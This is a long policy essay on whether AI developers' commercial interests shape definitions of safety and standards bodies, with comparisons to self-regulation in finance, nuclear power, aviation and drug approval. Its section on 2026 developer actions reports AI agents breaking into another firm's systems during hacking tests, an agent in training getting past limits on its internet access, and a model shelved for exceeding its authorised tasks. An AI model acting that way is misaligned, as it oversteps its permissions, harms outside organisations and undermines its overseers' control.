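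The European Commission can already move the AI Act's threshold in either direction, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, so raising it needs a different justification. If supporters argue that models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ have proved harmless, the Commission should ask for the test results and let outside specialists examine them. If they argue that the rules cost developers too much, the developers' engineers can document the cost, but the Commission and the legislators who can object to its decision must decide whether the saving justifies the added risk.

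## Do developers' interests shape what they mean by safety? Evidence from documents and policy insiders

An engineer can document her company's costs accurately and still have a narrow idea of what safety rules are for. If she thinks a safe model is one that won't explain how to make a nerve agent, she will test for that, and a chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking all night will look safe to her. This objection is more serious than a complaint about lobbying because a committee can ignore a lobbyist, but an engineer who sincerely shares her employer's idea of safety will write it into the definitions without being told to.

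### How an interest gets into a definition

No product is harmless, so whoever calls one safe has decided which harms count and how much of each is acceptable. Developers have reason to focus on harms they can measure and fix, especially if customers will pay for the fix. Their staff spend years on those harms and promote colleagues who are good at reducing them. Over time, they may come to think that safety just means reducing the harms on the company's list.

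In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) found something similar in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine as capable as a person. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out caring for a sick relative. Safety seems to be a thick concept too, and a committee can easily mistake a choice about values for a technical specification.

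The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made the best-known version of this criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, arguing that the harm a model does depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on its code. On this view, technical fixes alone can't make a model safe, and no group of experts should decide which risks count, least of all technologists by themselves.

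Their criticism also affects who counts as competent. The engineer knows most about safety if it is a property of the model. But if safety depends just as much on where people use the model, a ward nurse knows things about it that the engineer doesn't, and competence weighting should give the nurse more say too.

AI companies disagree with each other about safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco. It argues that openness, including publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), can make AI safer because outsiders can then inspect the model and build their own safeguards. Its co-authors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which release or host open models. Developers that sell access to closed models have more often treated releasing weights as a danger.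 Business models therefore seem to predict part of the disagreement, although a Google DeepMind employee also signed the paper and many other authors came from universities and non-profits. The companies may not have changed anyone's mind, since people who believe in openness may look for jobs at companies that practise it.

An employer's interest could affect the meaning of safety in at least five ways, and different evidence would be needed to detect each one:

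| Route | How it works | What would distinguish it from honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Companies recruit people who already share their idea of safety | Recruits' earlier views differ from those of equally qualified people the company rejected |
| Funding | Outside researchers choose topics that companies pay for | Researchers change topics when a grant starts or ends |
| Access to models | Outsiders can study only what companies let them see | A neglected topic attracts research once the data are available |
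| Choice of benchmarks | Harms that have a test get attention, and others don't | Companies drop a test when their own models do badly on it |
| Motivated reasoning | Staff demand less evidence for conclusions that suit their employer | Equally trained people read the same evidence differently depending on who pays them |

Experiments on auditors and forensic experts support the last route, but nobody has run them on developers' staff. A short list of harms isn't enough by itself to establish that any of these routes is operating. A biologist with no stake in AI might also put engineered pandemics ahead of addictive chatbots, because a pandemic could kill more people.

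### What policy insiders report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people who work on AI policy how industry influences it. They conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. These were the channels that interviewees mentioned most often:

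| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Putting the company's case to policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers know | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for prestigious people and companies | 7 |
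| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting came ahead of ordinary lobbying, as we would expect if industry mainly influences what people regard as the problem. But the interviewer showed everyone a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some of the answers. The researchers also didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviewees could describe what industry did in Washington, but not how engineers inside a company come to think about safety.

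Most interviewees did not believe industry had already captured American policy. They worried more about weak rules than about excessive ones written to keep out competitors. One described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. An engineer might have good technical reasons to recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP rather than 10²⁵, but she would also be recommending what her industry had lobbied for.

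Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so identifying it requires knowing what the public interest is. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. So even people outside the companies agreed on little except preventing harm, and that goal doesn't specify which harms to prevent.

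Accusations of capture can be self-interested too. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Thomas Metcalf's argument that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Dickinson's remedy, which many developers would welcome, is to avoid new laws about particular technologies and rely on general ones, such as those against fraud and negligence. The same conditions could equally support keeping AI-specific rules and taking the drafting away from the companies.

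The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers at four universities searched news articles published around large international AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. None of these depends on a special meaning of safety. On this evidence, companies mostly resist rules by appealing openly to growth and competition. But a gradual change in how engineers use the word "safety" would rarely make the news, so a search of news articles could easily have missed it.

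### Which harms the research covers

Companies did not invent the concern with catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that very capable AI might threaten human survival. It also describes the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Researchers later turned these worries into technical problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in the way its designers score it.

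In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined the resulting community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They describe people who share moral convictions as well as methods, and who have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. This counts against the idea that developers made up a convenient meaning of safety. But the engineer, the academic and the civil servant's adviser may also have learned about AI risk from the same websites, so their agreement that bioweapons matter most would be weaker evidence than it seems.

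In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends, while attention to bias declined. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters that arise once people are using a product, such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or copyright.

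The figure for the universities was 6%. If profit were the main reason for the neglect, researchers with nothing to sell should have had a much higher figure. They may have studied these topics so little because companies hold the records of how people use their models, which would support the access route, or because companies fund much of the field. They may also have found other questions more interesting. Strauss and colleagues favour giving outsiders access to data from deployed systems, which would also test whether access matters. If universities then studied persuasion and medical errors much more, a lack of access had probably held them back.

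Their method probably understates what companies do, because they left out system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, and searched only titles and abstracts for the high-stakes topics. Even so, safety and reliability made up about 15% to 18% of the companies' papers and 12% to 13% of the universities', depending on how one reads the printed totals. The companies therefore don't neglect safety research as a whole, so the complaint has to be about which kinds they choose.

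In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) chose a better test of the commercial explanation. They looked for work on addiction to chatbots and on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because a machine does the work. Reducing toxic language makes a company's product more attractive, whereas reducing addiction may lower its usage. If commercial interests affect what developers mean by safety, toxicity should get far more attention than addiction.

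A search of the technical documents for seven series of models from 2022 to 2025, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, found that discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning and that cybersecurity and weapons became more prominent later. The documents contained very little about addiction or deskilling. At the main AI research conferences, about 10 of some 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned effects on users' thinking or mental health. Two of these were about addiction and none were about deskilling.

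But academics wrote many of those conference papers, so the commercial explanation again works only if companies also influence academic research. Chalkidis and Søgaard think they do, but say that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception. They also suggest that some harms are easier to detect. A program can detect a slur in one sentence, while addiction shows up over months of conversations. A keyword search can also miss research that uses other terms for dependence on a chatbot.

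Developers' interests could influence safety standards through the measurements available. A committee choosing between a tested, inexpensive benchmark for toxic language and a proposal to follow users for a year will probably choose the benchmark, and the resulting standard will cover toxicity but leave out addiction. Each member may have made a sensible practical decision. But the benchmark exists because somebody paid for it, and companies had more reason to pay for it than for the year-long study.

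Outsiders don't often check the claims that are made. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found no independent replication, outside audit or external test of the central claim in any of them. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations at some length. Ten papers coded by one person can't give a reliable rate, and the study doesn't compare company authors with others. Still, it suggests that a committee using this literature will often have to take the researchers' word for their claims.

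### Safety work as an argument against rules

Real safety measures can also help a company avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) adapt the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. For example, a developer might avoid a compute threshold by using federated learning, which splits training across separate machines or organisations. Yew and Judge focus more on how publishing, testing and aligning models could help to change future law.

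Yew and Judge's argument about testing is the most relevant to standards. Developers present the capability tests in their safety frameworks as rigorous, but when lawmakers propose binding rules, the companies point out that the science of testing is young. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about California's SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that developers treat the tests as good enough to justify self-regulation but never law, and that more research on testing strengthens the case for self-regulation while legislation is delayed.

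But the two claims are compatible, because a company can revise a poor test next month, whereas a legislature may leave it in force for years. Developers are also not alone in saying that testing is immature. In the survey on thresholds, people outside the private sector were more worried about weak tests than those inside it. So the claim is probably true, and the companies also benefit from it.

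We could learn more from what a company proposes in the meantime. If immature tests are its real worry, it could support a law that requires developers to run the best available tests and show the results to a public body, without prescribing a method. A company that also opposes such a law needs a reason other than immature tests. Casper and his co-authors made much the same point about registration.

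Public bodies sometimes adopt the companies' language. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, AI models help to train another model by judging its answers against written principles. Yew and Judge report that the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that the method "ensures" that an AI follows its rules. A training method can make a behaviour more likely but can't ensure it. The archivists could have made this mistake just by taking the method's hopeful name literally, without any company misleading them. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes the broader complaint that the language of safety can make an exploitative system look respectable.

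Yew and Judge show that safety work *can* help companies resist regulation, but they rely on selected public statements. They do not claim that the tests or training methods fail. To show that companies did the work for this reason, we would need internal documents, or evidence that they neglected equally effective safety work that did not help them with lawmakers.

### What businesses put on the public record

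If developers control regulators through technical information, the formal comments that American agencies invite on proposed rules are one obvious place to look for evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 such comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, checked the results against comments they had labelled themselves, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

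A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The expected number was 2.32 times as high for civil society organisations and 2.40 times as high for universities, or more than nine sources each. Trade associations cited 1.67 times as many as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did. About half of business comments contained at least one self-citation, and the other groups did not differ reliably from this. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. A follow-up analysis did find that when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

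This is good evidence against one version of information capture, in which companies fill the public record with their own studies until officials see nothing else. The comments from the consumer organisation and the academic cite more sources for their length than the companies' comments do.

But the study measures how many sources a comment cites relative to its length, so a company could still overwhelm an agency with many comments or long ones. The business category covers every kind of firm, and frontier developers are presumably a small part of it. Tran and colleagues also could not see whether any citation affected a rule. Counting citations also misses other technical information. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results has nothing to cite, although those results may be what the agency most needs to know.

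The study does not test the influence of private access, such as the European code's workshops for model providers. A company that can talk to officials directly may put less effort into its written comment. To test that influence, researchers would need records of the meetings and drafts of the text from before and after them. They could then check whether the changes matched companies' private requests more closely than requests made by anyone in public.

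### How company frameworks have changed

The safety frameworks that companies write for themselves show what they mean by safety, and successive versions show whether that meaning changes when it becomes expensive. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, with safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Yew and Judge note that it also assured customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". Anthropic therefore did not expect the promise to cost it anything immediately.

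In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this change is serious. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful company carried on, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. Someone with no shares in the company could believe this. But the old promise depended on whether the safeguards were adequate, and the new one also depends on how close the competition is. A pause would hurt the company most in a close race, which is perhaps also when safety is most likely to suffer. The company can't easily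 know how good its rivals' unreleased models are, so it would be judging its lead on poor information, with a strong interest in the answer.

OpenAI had already made a similar change in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, where it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked capabilities and left it to other company policies. But in the same year, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The companies therefore don't all narrow the meaning of safety in the same way. Competition seems to have affected how firmly they commit themselves more consistently than which dangers they list.

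This matters for law as well. Under a statute like California's, a company that weakens its framework also weakens what the state can enforce.

### When developers act against their apparent interest

In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers did several things we would not expect from companies simply pursuing profit. These actions deserve extra weight as evidence only if they really went against the companies' interests.

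Some of these acts were pauses in training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

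These pauses cost money and delayed work, and the companies could have taken more risk instead. But the pauses also followed incidents, in one of which a company's software attacked another firm. That raised the prospect of lawsuits and investigations, so self-protection could explain the first pause just as well as impartial concern could. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, which suggests that the delay was bearable.

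The shelved release is harder to explain as a reaction to public pressure. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in the company's own tests. OpenAI gave up revenue because of evidence that outsiders might not have found before the release. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either. The decision shows that OpenAI acts on a kind of safety that its customers value, and is weak evidence of what it would do if a model were reliable, profitable and addictive.

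Companies make some damaging disclosures more freely than others. Hugging Face had reported the July attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI did go further than it had to by publishing a technical report and letting outside researchers examine what the agents had done. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. This disclosure looks more voluntary, although Anthropic may have expected the organisations to find out.

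OpenAI then called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, and three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for industry coordination and international cooperation on the speed of AI development. Sceptics will suspect that these proposals are an attempt to raise rivals' costs. If a rule cost every developer €20 million a year, a company with revenue of €20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of €40 million would spend half. The large company might gain more from the start-up's difficulties than it paid to comply.

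The history gives this suspicion only limited support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would protect them from competition. The paper argues against a central AI regulator, so it has no obvious bias toward presenting regulation as harmless. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that much of the industry fought SB 1047, although the bill applied only to the largest companies and a very narrow class of models. If big developers generally wanted rules in order to hold back small ones, more of them should have welcomed the bill.

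Officials can test the suspicion that developers' interests shape their safety proposals by looking at whom a proposal exempts. Revenue tests like those in the California and New York laws put most of the cost on the companies that can best afford it. A licence that every developer needs would be hardest on those that can least afford it. National rules might also help large companies by replacing stricter state ones, so officials should read what a proposal would repeal as carefully as what it would require.

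Another explanation is that developers are both sincere and self-interested. A company that believes the race is dangerous but won't stop alone has a good reason to want a rule that stops everyone. In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, and in September it asked for coordination. This explanation would make those two positions consistent. A general slowdown would also suit a company near the front, because it would preserve the companies' current ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, was trying to catch up, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The leaders of both companies may have been sincere, but each took the position that suited his company.

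Amodei's other proposal, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, may be the most informative. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a rule, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Much of a developer's influence over standards comes from knowing things that nobody else can check, and evaluators with real access would reduce that advantage. They would need to choose their own questions, including questions about harms missing from the company's framework, and to publish the answers without the company's approval. If the company chooses both the evaluators and the tests, the evaluations will mostly measure safety as the company already defines it.

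## What other industries show about rules written by insiders

An organisation set up by the developers may soon choose the evaluators. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Other industries have let insiders write or apply safety rules for decades, so there is some record of how such arrangements turn out.

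### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis made the original proposal in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, when he was still running Google DeepMind. He wanted the United States to create a federally overseen standards body, funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

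Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and other experts would sit with people from industry, government and the open-source community. This design would give weight to competence, with some protection against partiality. But of these members, only those from government would speak for the people a model might injure. The body would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and so whom its rules cover.

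The federal part of the plan did not last. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, cites a July Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, summarizing The Information's report in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts could be true. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

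The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself, and nobody has explained how it would enforce anything. 李 adds that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

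Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs rules, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Both men run companies that might have to follow standards written by their rivals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has no such stake, and he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while asking for exemptions from competition law, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

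The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Unnamed people who spoke to The Information are the source for its name, timetable and candidates to lead it, and later articles differ on details. ETV Bharat reports that the companies were approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive, while 李 reports that some candidates had not yet been contacted.

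On 29 September, six companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord. It commits them to internal controls, outside assessment and regular meetings to agree on standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Zuckerberg's position. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

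### Stockbrokers under the SEC

FINRA knows more about day-to-day broking than the SEC does, but the SEC has the final say. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline it. Firms that deal in shares with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business. The three AI companies' plan gives no one the SEC's role and, so far, doesn't make membership compulsory.

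The SEC's role proved its value in the 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran and policed the Nasdaq market. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* by William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares it studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. An SEC investigation concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association had to separate its regulatory work from the market and give outsiders at least half the seats on its boards.

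The self-regulator had the expertise to spot this, but two academics found it instead, using price records that anyone could buy. The SEC could then force a change. An outsider who suspected that the AI companies' tests were too easy would need comparable records of test results and somebody with authority over the standards body to complain to.

FINRA's later record is mixed. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement who thought its fines were so low that some large firms found paying them cheaper than complying. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG works for lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, had less reason to favour either side.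 They found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Their data came from a public register that FINRA runs, so FINRA does at least publish data that its critics can use. None of these studies can show whether a government agency doing the same job would have been stricter.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

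The best example of successful self-regulation is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants, stations its own inspectors at them and can shut them down.

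*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book on the system, takes its title from the companies' belief that another accident anywhere would threaten all of them. This belief gave competent insiders a selfish reason to be strict with each other. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later, but the Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so we can't attribute the whole decline to INPO.

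Peer pressure wasn't always enough. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives soon left. In Rees's account, companies listened to INPO because they feared the government regulator. On this reading, an AI standards authority with no regulator behind it would have as little influence on developers as INPO had on Peach Bottom's managers before 1987.

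A regulator can also favor the companies it oversees. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant's owner postpone an inspection, largely to spare the owner the cost. Visits by INPO, the industry's own safety organization, had not prevented the problem either.

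Like nuclear companies, AI developers fear that one company's accident could bring restrictions on all of them. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could share safety methods without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete fiercely, and much of what a visiting engineer would learn is commercially valuable. Competition may matter less than this suggests. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no decline in safety at plants that were sold to companies selling power in competitive markets, though INPO and the Commission both still monitored those plants.

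### When the regulator handed the work to Boeing

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe AI models. The FAA has had this power over aircraft for decades, and it has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking because it can't employ enough specialists. Engineers on Boeing's payroll approved parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

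Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases new software, MCAS, had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described how MCAS was certified in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

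Part of the trouble was how Boeing defined MCAS. In 2013, its staff worried that the FAA might require more certification work and pilot training if they presented MCAS as a new function, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed. More training could have been expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed time in a simulator. The engineer on the compute committee faces the same kind of temptation when she decides whether fine-tuning is part of a training run.

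Boeing's staff were competent. In 2015 one of the authorised engineers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The concern proved justified, but it stayed inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know that Boeing had later made MCAS considerably more powerful. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials.

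So the FAA kept the final say in law but lacked the knowledge to use it. This is a fairly pure case of information capture, and a regulator advised by the Standards Authority could end up in the same position. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA approval over the individual engineers, forbidding companies to interfere with them, and limiting delegation of new and safety-critical features.

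Congress kept delegation, and there was a case for doing so. Earlier that year, an expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation had reported that the system was effective, citing the very low accident rate of American airlines. Delegation seems to work well for familiar parts such as seats and wiring, where the FAA knows what a good test looks like. It seems less suited to new systems such as MCAS, and most of the dangerous capabilities in frontier models are also new.

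### Drug advisers with conflicts of interest

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most carefully studied arrangement. It employs its own scientists and consults committees of outside specialists on difficult decisions. These committees usually vote in public, but the agency decides. Each drug committee has an industry representative who can speak but not vote. This resembles the arrangement in which an engineer testifies and other people decide.

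Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the FDA went against 22% of its advisory committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015 (*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, 2019). In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee. It can overrule its advisers partly because its own staff have read the full trial data. The FAA's staff had no equivalent data for MCAS.

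Leading specialists on a drug have often worked for its manufacturer. The FDA can therefore grant a waiver that lets someone with a financial conflict take part in an advisory committee if the committee needs their expertise. Congress limited these waivers in 2007 and removed the limit in 2012, after complaints that seats were hard to fill. Two studies offer some evidence of how the conflicts affected votes.

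*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one member declared a conflict at 73% of them, and hardly any members recused themselves. Excluding the conflicted members would have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drugs, but would not have reversed the result of any meeting. Supporters of conflict-of-interest waivers can fairly conclude that the committees gained expertise with only a modest effect on their votes.

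*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used more data and examined which kinds of ties mattered. Committee members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. Those who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had about six times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

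This could mislead someone designing an AI committee. A consultant who has worked for three developers may well be neutral about whether one of them has tested its new model properly. But on a question such as whether the compute threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, all three may want the same thing, and her ties would then reinforce each other rather than cancel out. Recusal rules borrowed from drug regulation would therefore suit decisions about individual models better than the writing of general standards.

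Money also affects the evidence that reaches a committee. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 earlier papers. Studies paid for by a drug or device company were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The data on harmful effects were too thin to show a difference either way.

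Some of this gap could arise honestly, because a company might choose to study its more promising products. But a standards committee should worry that the sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on one of them, keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. The reviewers therefore suspected that bias entered in ways those checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative. An AI evaluation that a developer pays for could likewise follow every accepted method and still be designed around an easier question.

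### Who pays the auditor, and who speaks for the public

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. For about half the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

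Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many plants as just below the legal limit when their pollution was actually above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements.

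The White House accord works more like Gujarat's old system. Its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The planned Standards Authority would improve on this if it assigned auditors to companies and paid the auditors itself. Certifying auditors would help less, because a certified auditor can still lose a client by being strict.

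*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, goes further and proposes dividing up the work. It compares developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under its proposal, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, institutions with a public-interest record would run the evaluations, and no AI company's money would go towards deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would also have to promise money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

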